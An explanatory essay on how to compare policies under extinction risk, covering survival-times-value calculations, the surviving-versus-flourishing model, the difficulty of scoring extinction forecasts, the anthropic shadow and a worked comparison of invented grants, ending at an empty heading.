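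This idea applies well to policy because governments can often adopt one part of a policy without the others. Suppose the risky policy consists of two measures. One lets companies build data centres faster, which adds 5 to the value of every future that survives. The other ends safety testing, which causes the loss of the 30 futures. Over all 100 futures, the full package is worth 63 and the cautious policy 72, but faster building with safety testing is worth 76.5. The method works only if the measures can be separated. If the new data centres made safety testing impossible, the third option would not exist.

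Zhao and colleagues also propose dividing each patient's time. If a patient would live 6 months without a treatment and 12 months with it, they compare how he would fare with and without it during the first 6 months, when he would be alive either way. They describe the other 6 months separately, so that a doctor can see whether the treatment adds good months or only prolongs his decline. Unlike the survivor average causal effect, this method covers every patient. But they warn that at the end of the shared period the untreated patient is about to die and may already be in poor health, so a comparison at that moment can favour the treatment that keeps him alive longer.

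The same division makes sense for a civilization. Suppose humanity would last 5 more decades under one policy and 50 under another, and each decade is worth 3 under the first policy and 2 under the second. Over the 5 shared decades, the first policy is ahead by 15 to 10, but the 45 extra decades under the second are worth 90. Separating the two periods shows why people who care mainly about the next few decades might disagree with people who care about the whole future, even if they accept the same forecasts. Zhao and colleagues' warning could apply in reverse, though, because a society racing to build a dangerous technology may be at its richest just before the disaster.

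### Multiplying survival by value

If non-survival is worth 0, the expected value of an option is p × V, where p is its chance of survival and V is its average value if survival occurs. A policy with V = 100 and an 85% chance of survival is worth 85. One with V = 95 and a 90% chance is worth 85.5, so it is slightly better, although it would rank lower if only V were compared.

The rule also shows how much value is worth giving up for safety. Raising the chance of survival from 85% to 90% justifies losing up to 5.6% of V, since 85 ÷ 90 = 0.944. Raising it from 10% to 15%, also 5 points, justifies losing up to a third. The comparison depends only on the ratio of the two chances, so an analyst can still leave out a background hazard that lowers both in the same proportion. Even the ratio is hard to estimate, because human extinction has no precedent.

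Each option needs its own V. An analyst who applied the risky policy's average of 100 to both policies would value the cautious one at 0.9 × 100 = 90, when it is worth only 72. The 30 futures that the cautious policy saves are worth 40 each, and the analyst can't infer this from forecasts for the other 60.

V must also be measured from the right starting point. Suppose today's world would score 90 on the scale that gives the two policies 100 and 95, and an economist reports their results as improvements on today, of 10 and 5. Multiplying these by the chances of survival gives 8.5 for the riskier policy and 4.5 for the safer one, which reverses the ranking. The error arises because zero on the economist's scale means "no change from today", so the calculation treats extinction as no worse than that.

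### If non-survival is not worth zero

Let z be the value of what happens if humanity does not survive. The cautious policy is then worth 72 + 0.1z and the risky one 60 + 0.4z, so caution is better only if z is below 40. Out of every 100 futures, the cautious policy in effect replaces 30 worth z each with 30 worth 40 each. The closer comparison is more sensitive to z, since the policy with a 90% chance of survival loses its lead if z is above 10.

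One reason z might be above zero is that something else could take humanity's place. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell discuss this in the *Supplement* (2025) to *Better Futures*, an essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI. They think that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years available. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of space if nobody from Earth did.

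If they are right, z depends on the cause of extinction. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave other species that could evolve to take our place, while a hostile AI that spread through space might prevent any species from doing so. An analyst who compares a policy against pandemics with one against AI therefore shouldn't automatically set z to zero for both.

Some surviving futures might also be worse than extinction, for example if they contained vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. The p × V rule still works, because V can include negative values, but a higher chance of survival isn't always an improvement. Suppose that 29 of the 30 futures saved by caution are worth 40 each and the last is worth −2,000. The cautious policy is then worth 51.6, less than the risky policy's 60, even though its surviving futures average 57. The futures that a particular policy saves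 must be better, on average, than whatever would replace them, so it isn't enough for survival to be good on average.

People who fear such futures don't have to favour extinction. They could look for a measure that prevents the one terrible future and keeps the other 29, which would raise the value of caution to 71.6. If the terrible future were one of the 60 that survive under either policy, it would lower the value of both policies equally and wouldn't affect the choice between them.

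Other views give no weight to people who would otherwise never exist, so they count extinction as bad only because of what it does to people who are alive. That still leaves strong reasons to prevent it. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million when it decides how much to spend on safety. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that, at that rate, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans.

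The date of the catastrophe matters much more on these views. If the risky policy ended humanity in 2060, it would kill billions of people who are alive now. If it did so in 2200, everyone now alive would already be dead and have no stake in humanity's survival. Someone who counts only present people can therefore leave the premise "if humanity survives 2200" out of the comparison, and a small benefit today could justify the risky policy. A milder version of the view would also count the early deaths of people alive in 2200, but not the loss of the generations that would have followed.

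### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell apply the same multiplication to the broader choice between work that makes survival more likely and work that makes the future better if humanity survives. In their model, the value of the future is S × F. S ("surviving") is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F ("flourishing") is the expected value of the future given survival. F is 1 for a future about as good as one could realistically hope for, at the 99.99th percentile of the values a person thinks possible.

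"Survival" is defined here by a future's value. A future counts as non-survival if its value is locked within 0.1 percentage points of zero on this scale, even if some people are still alive. An AI takeover that left a few humans alive with no influence could count as non-survival.

The model also leaves out the risk in later centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that none of the options affects this risk, so it cancels out of the comparison. If wiser institutions would also make later centuries safer, the model would understate the value of building them.

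They illustrate the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, so that the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Adding one percentage point to F gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and adding one to S gains 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, an eighth as much. They prefer to compare the gains from closing 1% of the gap between each variable and its maximum. F is 90 points short and S is 20 points short, so the gains are 0.0072 for F and 0.0002 for S, a ratio of 36 to 1. Other values they consider reasonable give ratios from 1.9 to 9,801, and they lean towards something like 100.

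Some people think 80% is far too optimistic. A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary of the series, argued that the chance of survival is far below its maximum, mainly because AI that is smarter than people is hard to align. A lower S shrinks the ratio a lot but doesn't easily bring it below 1. With S at 20% and F still at 10%, the ratio is 2.25. Flourishing has the larger shortfall, measured in lost value, whenever (1 − F) × S is greater than (1 − S) × F, which simplifies to S > F. A pessimist about survival would have to put S below 10% to reverse the result, unless she also put F above 10%.

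### From room for improvement to priority

A large shortfall shows how much could be gained, but not how much a given effort would gain. With S at 80% and F at 10%, raising S by one point does as much good as raising F by an eighth of a point. The model doesn't include the effort needed to raise F by that much, so it can't show whether doing so is as easy as it sounds.

MacAskill and Trammell fill this gap with rough estimates. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, and that work on it is 10 to 100 times less tractable, meaning that the same resources produce less progress. They treat these two factors as roughly cancelling out. But if we multiply the ends of their ranges, including the range for the shortfalls, work on flourishing could be anywhere from a fifth as valuable as work on survival to about 98,000 times as valuable. Their conclusion that the two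 are at least comparable in value therefore depends on their judgment about where in this range the true figure lies.

They say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability. Flourishing is neglected partly because few people care about questions such as how humanity will use resources outside the solar system, and that also makes it hard to win support. Rules for space or for the rights of AI systems may need international agreement, whereas a country or company can stockpile protective equipment on its own. The work may also come too late. MacAskill and Trammell wrote in August 2025 that some of it looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. The AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which weakens the case for that work.

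But they recall that work on AI takeover also seemed hopeless a decade ago, and that research and new organizations made it practical. They think people can start with smaller versions of the problems, such as rights to mine asteroids. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill suggests finding out how tractable such work is, but isn't confident that it deserves a higher priority than survival.

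Forethought's later article *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers two things an F of 10% might mean. The quality of the future could depend on what people do now. Or humanity could be 90% likely to be on course for a poor future that nobody can change, and otherwise almost sure to flourish, which would leave little for anyone to influence. The article models this uncertainty and finds that it makes work on flourishing look about half as promising, which would lower a ratio from 36 to 18. The model uses the share of worlds that flourish by default as a guide to how tractable the work is, a step Forethought calls contentious.

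MacAskill and Trammell have another argument for flourishing, which resembles the example of the 30 poorer futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 38 ÷ 40, or 95%. The future she saved is then worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9% on average. They compare this with the 10% average of the two worlds and conclude that preventing catastrophes is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. (Among futures that survive anyway, the average is 12%, because well-run worlds survive more often, so the drop is really about sixfold.)

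This result depends on how the work reduces risk. It holds for a measure that prevents the same share of catastrophes in both worlds, since most catastrophes happen in the badly run one. A measure that added one percentage point to the chance of survival in either world would save equal numbers of good and bad futures, worth 10% on average. The correlation could also be reversed. If a given amount of computing power can support far more capable AI than people expect, an AI takeover may be more likely, but the futures without one may also be better. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing but accept that it is debatable.

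### When survival is unlikely

One reply to *Better Futures* accepts the multiplication but argues that it gives poor guidance to people who think humanity will probably not survive. If survival is likely, the futures in which humanity survives are mostly ordinary, and forecasters can estimate their value by extending current trends. If survival is unlikely, something unusual probably happened in the futures where humanity survives. For example, a war or terrorist attack may have destroyed the data centres, or a small group may have used AI to seize power.

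An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 90 futures in 100 are ordinary and 10 are unusual, and humanity survives in 55% of the unusual ones. If it also survives in 90% of the ordinary ones, only 6% of surviving futures are unusual. If it survives in just 5% of the ordinary ones, 55% of surviving futures are unusual, and a forecaster who asks how good an ordinary future would be is describing fewer than half of the futures in which humanity survives.

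Unusual futures also differ from one another, so a measure that helps in some may do harm in others. Moving power from AI companies to governments might improve a future where humanity survives because governments act wisely, and worsen one where it survives because they blunder into a war that stops AI development. The event that saves humanity may also undo earlier work. For example, a war could undo carefully drafted AI laws.

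This doesn't change the p × V rule, but it makes V much harder to estimate, and a pessimist may not even know whether a measure would raise or lower it. She should ask forecasters how humanity survived before asking how good the future will be. If, for example, survival depended only on luck in training one AI system, with a 1% chance of a good result, the surviving futures would be very rare but otherwise ordinary, and the usual forecasts would still apply to them.

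## Estimating the chance of survival when only survivors can check

An analyst who multiplies the probability of survival by value needs to estimate that probability for each option. We normally judge forecasters by scoring their forecasts afterwards, but nobody will be left to score a forecast of human extinction if it comes true.

The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect score is 0, and all other scores are negative. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability p, and she reports q. If somebody could score her in every future, her expected score would be

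p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p, so she does best by being honest. But in the futures where humanity dies out, she gets no score, so the first term disappears and leaves

(1 − p) × log(1 − q).

This is highest at q = 0 for every p below 1. The table shows the effect for a forecaster who believes the risk is 10%.

| Probability she reports | Expected score if somebody scores every future | Expected score if only survivors can score her |
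|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.362 | −0.201 |
| 10% | −0.325 | −0.095 |
| 1% | −0.470 | −0.009 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 0 |

Other standard scoring rules have the same flaw. If only survivors can score forecasts, the rules reward forecasts conditional on survival, and the chance of extinction given survival is zero.

The flaw also affects questions that aren't about survival, though less severely. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI by 2100 in 60 out of 100 futures, and thinks it will kill everyone in 20 of those 60. If nothing else threatens humanity and forecasts are scored in 2100, she will be scored in only 80 futures, 40 of which contain AGI. She therefore gets the best expected score by reporting a 50% chance of AGI, although she believes the chance is 60%.

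### What Metaculus users say about extinction

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public, has hosted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* since 2017 (jzima, 2017). By October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered, and their combined forecast was 1%. It was also 1% in January 2025, with a range from 0.1% to 8%.

One user, half joking, recommended giving the lowest possible probability of extinction, because nobody will care about the points if humanity dies out. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one commenter worries that other forecasters take this advice seriously. Another replies that it hardly matters. He puts the chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100 at 6%, the chance that a given user is still alive at 1%, and the chance that such a user would still care about the points at 15%. Multiplied together, these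 give a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 that the points will matter to a given user, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh them.

The reply is convincing for a question that closes in 2100. The incentive to report zero is stronger for a question like "Will humans go extinct by 2030?", because a forecaster can expect to live to enjoy the reward. But a weak incentive to lie doesn't make the 1% accurate. Honest forecasters get almost no reward either, and nobody can get better at forecasting extinction by seeing how earlier forecasts turned out.

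Metaculus also offers an indirect route to the same probability. Its Ragnarök series asks whether a catastrophe will happen, what would cause it and how many people it would kill. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asks about the first step. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* also asks whether AI would be the cause, and a further question from Metaculus asks whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. A separate question asks whether extinction would follow if the population fell below 400 million, which is about 5% of today's. These are the latest figures available, mostly from October 2025:

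| Question | Combined forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within any five years before 2100? | 35% | 413 |
| If a global catastrophe occurs, will AI be the cause? | 25% | 468 |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it cut the population by at least 95%? | 30% | 309 |
| If the population falls below 400 million, will extinction follow within 20 years? | 22% | 44 |

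Multiplying the first three gives a 2.6% chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post that compares such figures, describes earlier versions of them as contradictory. The direct question then gave a 0.3% chance of extinction, while the series implied a 12% chance of losing 95% of the population to any cause. But losing 95% of the population is not extinction. Multiplying by the 22% in the last row as well gives about a 0.6% chance of extinction from AI, which is consistent with the 1% for all causes.

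Other forecasts on the site are harder to reconcile. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 2%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, as the LEAP panel thinks, that forecast alone implies an extinction risk of about 1.6% this century. The same page listed a 2% chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. For total extinction risk to be only 1%, humanity would have to survive in at least half of those cases. Rounding may explain part of these gaps, and different people answered each question.

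The product is also unstable. In August 2025, Tamay's page listed 22% rather than 30% for the third question in the table, which would make the first product 1.9%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes a forecaster who says that one of his comments arguably moved the Metaculus estimates by about 10%. An analyst could reasonably conclude that Metaculus users put extinction risk in the low single digits or below, but shouldn't rely on the difference between 1% and 2%.

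### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for rare disasters because it penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who calls a disaster impossible scores minus infinity if it happens. But nobody can impose that penalty after an extinction, so they also propose a target that people can check straight away.

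In their method, reciprocal scoring, organizers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams. Each team predicts the other's median forecast, and the organizers score the prediction within days. A forecaster who expects the other team to think carefully and answer honestly should predict a median close to her own best guess about the truth. Karger and an earlier group of co-authors found that people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the events themselves, but the researchers could check those events soon afterwards.

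The score still rewards agreement rather than truth. Suppose everyone on both teams believes the chance of extinction is 20%, but expects the others to say 5% because a well-known book gives that figure. Everyone reports 5% and gets a perfect score. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams might collude, guess lazily or share a misconception. They try to prevent the first two by hiding each team's initial beliefs from the other, but this doesn't help if both teams have read the same misleading book.

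Readers may also mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events. This confusion led the Forecasting Research Institute to reword its LEAP report.

Karger and colleagues would also use the method to compare policies, by asking each team how the risk would change if a government adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This avoids the problem with the question about fallout shelters, where an expert might treat the government's decision to build as a sign of danger. It also gives the analyst the difference in the chance of survival between two options, which matters more for the choice than the overall chance. But these answers are even harder to check than forecasts of extinction, because if the government doesn't adopt the policy immediately, nobody will see what would have happened.

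### The tournament of 2022

The largest trial of reciprocal scoring on extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the debate between experts and generalists that Clancy used for his pandemic estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Its generalists were "superforecasters", people with strong records on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants earned bonuses if they both wrote persuasive explanations of their forecasts and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

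Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports these medians for the period up to 2100. The catastrophes in the first row kill at least 10% of humanity.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. One of them blamed the format, in which a dozen mostly anonymous people exchanged written comments, sometimes a week apart. Another said that a single forecast about pandemics had taken 90 minutes. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to alarming ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism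 movement, where extinction is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction. This would be encouraging if skill at predicting opinions carried over to predicting extinction, but it could also mean that people with typical views can easily guess what others think. Someone who gives extinction a 30% chance and assumes that other sensible people do too will get a poor reciprocal score, whether or not she is right about extinction.

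The wording of a question can also greatly change the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they were asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had measured it. Even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would exceed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts.

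The superforecasters and Ord also disagree about which hazard is larger. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by nuclear war was 0.074%, about seven times their 0.01% for engineered pathogens. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war. His figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

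The tournament also included short-term questions, partly to test whether near-term accuracy could identify the better long-term forecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, an article by the Forecasting Research Institute, says that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on the questions resolved by mid-2025. Their similar accuracy gives an analyst no good reason to prefer the 1% estimate to the 6% estimate.

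In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. An average of the two would represent neither group's view.

In 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, both from any source and directly from AI (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Someone will probably be alive to check the answers, which makes these questions easier to score. But an analyst who needs the chance of extinction must still judge how likely such a catastrophe is to kill everyone.

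### Asking about earlier events

Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, researchers can ask about earlier events that would make extinction more or less likely. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They used the answers to write 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the outcome.

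Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their forecasts of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast. A dramatic event scores low if it is very unlikely, and so does a likely event that would barely change it.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response. It provided 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, while the best of the popular questions provided 0.28%. Even a well-chosen question about the next few decades would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about extinction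 unresolved.

A conditional tree arranges such questions into branches. Suppose one forecaster gives a serious warning event by 2030 a 20% chance. She puts the chance of extinction at 30% if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. A second forecaster also gives the warning event 20%, but puts extinction at 3% and 0.5%, for an overall forecast of 1%. In 2030 we can score them on the warning event, but they will get identical scores, and nothing we learn by then will show whose probabilities of extinction were better.

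The tree records what each forecaster would count as evidence. If the event happens and the first forecaster stays at 10%, we can ask why she didn't move to 30% as she said she would. Karger and colleagues also suggest favouring questions whose answers would bring forecasters closer together. They score each question by dividing the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches by the typical disagreement within each branch. But a question can score well because all the forecasters share the same mistaken theory.

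The method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that eight forecasters are too few for firm conclusions. The superforecasters found questions about concrete harm most informative, while the experts also valued questions about alignment, so an event that convinced one group might not convince the other.

### Leaving the judgment to historians

A user of Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, created the market *If humanity survives this century, what alpha will we retroactively assign*. It will resolve in 2100, when a panel of experts will estimate what chance humanity had, as of January 2024, of surviving until then. The panel will know that humanity survived, so the market is designed to remove the effect of that knowledge.

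The panel will state its estimate as a beta distribution, which expresses uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, alpha and beta. These work roughly like counts of successes and failures, and the average probability is alpha ÷ (alpha + beta). Seeing one more success adds 1 to alpha, so the market subtracts 1 from the panel's alpha. If the panel gives an alpha of 2 and a beta of 1, its average chance of survival is 67%. The correction lowers alpha to 1, which reduces the average to 50%.

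The correction removes the effect of survival itself on the panel's estimate, but not the effect of anything else the panel has learned. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe, with a 5% risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 60% risk. The overall risk is 32.5%. If the panel of historians in 2100 can tell which kind of world it lives in, it will estimate the risk at 5% or 60%. But 95 in 100 safe worlds reach 2100 and only 40 in 100 dangerous ones do, so the average estimate among surviving panels will be about 21%. Subtracting 1 from alpha hardly changes this, because such a well-informed panel will use very large values for alpha and beta. A trader who predicts the panel's estimate well will therefore understate the risk.

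### Paying the pessimist first

People can also bet on extinction if the pessimist gets the money now and repays it only if humanity survives. For example, the economist Bryan Caplan reportedly paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. Yudkowsky is to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

The bet is in effect a loan for 13 years that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Let r be the yearly interest rate after inflation and p the chance that the world ends first. The bet is fair when the $100 with interest equals the expected repayment:

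$100 × (1 + r)¹³ = $200 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ ÷ 2.

| Real interest rate | Probability at which the bet is fair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Odds of two to one correspond to a forecast of 50% only if we ignore interest. At an interest rate of 2%, both men would break even on average if the risk were 35%, so we can infer only that Yudkowsky probably put the risk above 35% and Caplan probably put it below. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow only at 6%, he would gain from the bet even if he thought the risk was zero.

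Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay even if the world survived, the bet would be worth taking at a rate of 2% only if he put the risk below 28%.

Bets of this kind are a poor way to measure small risks. At 2% interest, a perfectly safe loan of $100 grows to $129.36 after 13 years. A 1% chance that the world ends before then raises the fair repayment to $130.67. Raising the interest rate from 2% to 2.08% would have the same effect, so we can't tell from a bet whether somebody thinks the risk is 1% or zero unless we know her interest rate almost exactly.

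### Reading a past that only survivors recorded

We can also use evidence such as craters and layers of volcanic ash to estimate how often natural hazards have struck. But everyone who has examined this evidence lives on a planet where life survived. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the histories that contain no observers the "anthropic shadow". They argued that the record makes potentially fatal events look rarer than they are.

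*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) works through an example in which each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption and life has a 10% chance of surviving each one. In any period, there is a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives. Planets that still have observers will therefore have had eruptions in about 5 ÷ 55, or one in 11, of their past periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

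The gap depends on how deadly the eruptions are:

| Chance that an eruption ends all life | Share of past periods with an eruption, as survivors see it | True rate of 50% divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 1.0% | 50.5 |

If Ćirković and his colleagues are right, this bias doesn't cancel out when we compare hazards. If two hazards were equally common, the deadlier one would look rarer in the record, and an analyst who ranked them by past frequency would underestimate it.

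Thomas, a philosopher, argues that the anthropic shadow is "essentially irrelevant to estimating risks". He accepts the arithmetic in the table but thinks it leaves out half the evidence. Our survival is also evidence, because long survival would be very unlikely if deadly events were common.

Suppose humanity has survived three centuries, and we think the risk of extinction was either 10% or 50% in each. The chance of surviving all three is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the risk was 10% and 0.5³ = 0.125 if it was 50%. If we first thought the two equally likely, we should now think the probability that the lower risk is correct is 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.125) = 85%. The expected risk for the next century is then about 16%. Someone who didn't count survival as evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else, would stay at even odds and expect a risk of 30%.

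The same reasoning removes the factor of 5.5. Suppose a planet has survived 11 periods with exactly one eruption, and 90% of eruptions are fatal. Compare a true rate of one in 11 with a true rate of one in two:

- Life has a 39% chance of surviving all 11 periods at the lower rate, but only 0.14% at the higher one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by 281 to 1.
- Among planets that survive, 9.9% have exactly one eruption at the lower rate and 38.6% at the higher one. The single eruption therefore favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.
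- Together they favour the lower rate by 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

The odds are also 72 to 1 if we count one eruption in 11 periods and ignore that eruptions can be fatal. Ignoring fatality works in general because, once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that life survived them all depends on how deadly each one was, not on how often eruptions happen. The past frequency is therefore a fair guide to the true rate, however deadly the hazard, and a comparison between hazards has no bias to cancel.

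### Whether survival counts as evidence

It can still seem wrong to learn from something we were bound to observe. Thomas compares this to the reasoning of someone who finds ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and concludes that the diet prevents heart attacks. The fact that none of the ten has died of a heart attack proves nothing, because she chose people who had already lived to 100. If she had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

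To show which case ours resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where nobody is in danger. She could have seen life on Earth die out, so she can certainly treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this should affect their estimates of how often volcanoes erupt.

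The argument depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world, and philosophers disagree about this. Suppose you know that the world contains either 10 people or 100, but not which person you are. You then learn that you are one particular person, Jacob. The chance of this was 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so it seems to be evidence for the small world. Eruptions that end life reduce the number of people who ever live, so the same reasoning would suggest that such eruptions are frequent.

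Some philosophers reply that your existence is evidence for a world with many people, which offsets the effect. Thomas prefers to trust ordinary reasoning about chances and not worry about what someone should believe if she had no idea who she was. Otherwise, he says, our views about an ordinary coin might depend on how the toss affects the number of people who ever live. Someone who rejects his answer would have to revise Jill's estimate as well as Jack's, even though Jill's existence never depended on the volcanoes. The worry would then be about the number of observers, not the impossibility of observing one's own extinction.

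The dispute affects published estimates of natural risk. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's age, about 200,000 years, to estimate how likely natural causes are to drive us extinct in a given year. On a simple calculation, surviving this long is a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. But they worried that a species might need a long time to produce anyone able to study its history. If that took the full 200,000 years, humanity's survival would provide no evidence about the risk under their adjusted method. Thomas replies that the adjustment takes for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, which is itself strong evidence of low risk. When he includes that evidence, he gets the original estimate again.

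In other cases, the two approaches give similar answers. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the frequency of events that would destroy whole regions of space, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics. To avoid relying on our survival, they used the date when the Earth formed, and concluded that such events happen no more than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's simpler method gives 4.5 billion years.

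Thomas's argument is persuasive for hazards whose rate has been stable over a long period, such as asteroids and volcanoes, but much less reassuring about new ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for about 80 years. The chance of surviving that long is 45% if they carry a 1% risk of extinction each year and 92% if the risk is 0.1%, so our survival favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1.

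Close calls provide a little more evidence. In Thomas's example, Jack knows how deadly each eruption is, but nobody knows how close past nuclear crises came to disaster. Suppose there have been ten serious crises, each with a 50% chance of ending humanity. We would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving them all, so we can more or less rule that out. But our chance of surviving would have been about 35% if each crisis carried a 10% risk, and about 90% if each carried a 1% risk. We can't tell from history alone which of those is closer to the truth, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

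## Working through a full comparison and reporting it

A funder can pay for one of three grants, which all cost the same. Grant B would support research on controlling advanced AI, and would cut the risk that AI causes human extinction this century by a tenth. Grant C would strengthen international institutions, and would make the future 0.2% more valuable if humanity survives. Grant D would do the same work on a smaller scale and add 0.1%. (The grants and their effects are invented, and Option A is to fund nothing.)

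Let a surviving future be worth 1 without any grant, and let extinction be worth 0. As in MacAskill and Trammell's model, the value of an option is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if humanity survives. If a is the risk of extinction from AI and S is the chance of surviving every hazard, the grants add:

- B: 0.1 × a
- C: 0.002 × S
- D: 0.001 × S

Grant C adds twice as much as Grant D for any S above zero. Neither grant changes the chance of survival, and neither is worth anything after extinction, so the premise "if humanity survives" can be left out of the comparison. The funder can prefer C to D without consulting any forecasts.

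She can't compare B and C in this way, because B's only effect is to raise the chance of survival. She needs a forecast of the risk, and could start with the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI and 1% from all causes, and the experts gave 3% and 6%. The table shows the gains in points, where 100 points is the value of one surviving future.

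| | Gain if humanity survives | Gain on the superforecasters' figures | Gain on the experts' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Grant C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Grant D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

An adviser who looked only at the first column would recommend C and put B last. That recommendation is right if the superforecasters are right, though only by luck. If the experts are right, it gives up 0.11 points. (B's gains are slightly too high, because other hazards would end a few of the futures it saves. If the hazards are independent, 0.30 becomes 0.29.)

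B and C are equally good when 0.1 × a = 0.002 × S, so the break-even AI risk is 2% of S, or about 2%. Raising the total risk from 1% to 6% only lowers the break-even point from 1.98% to 1.88%. The funder can therefore ignore most of the disagreement about other hazards and concentrate on whether the risk from AI is above or below 2%.

The two groups fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and they did about equally well on the tournament's short-term questions. If the funder gives them equal weight, C is slightly ahead, with 0.19 points to B's 0.17. B becomes the better choice only if she gives the experts more than about 59% of the weight.

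### Using the newest forecasts

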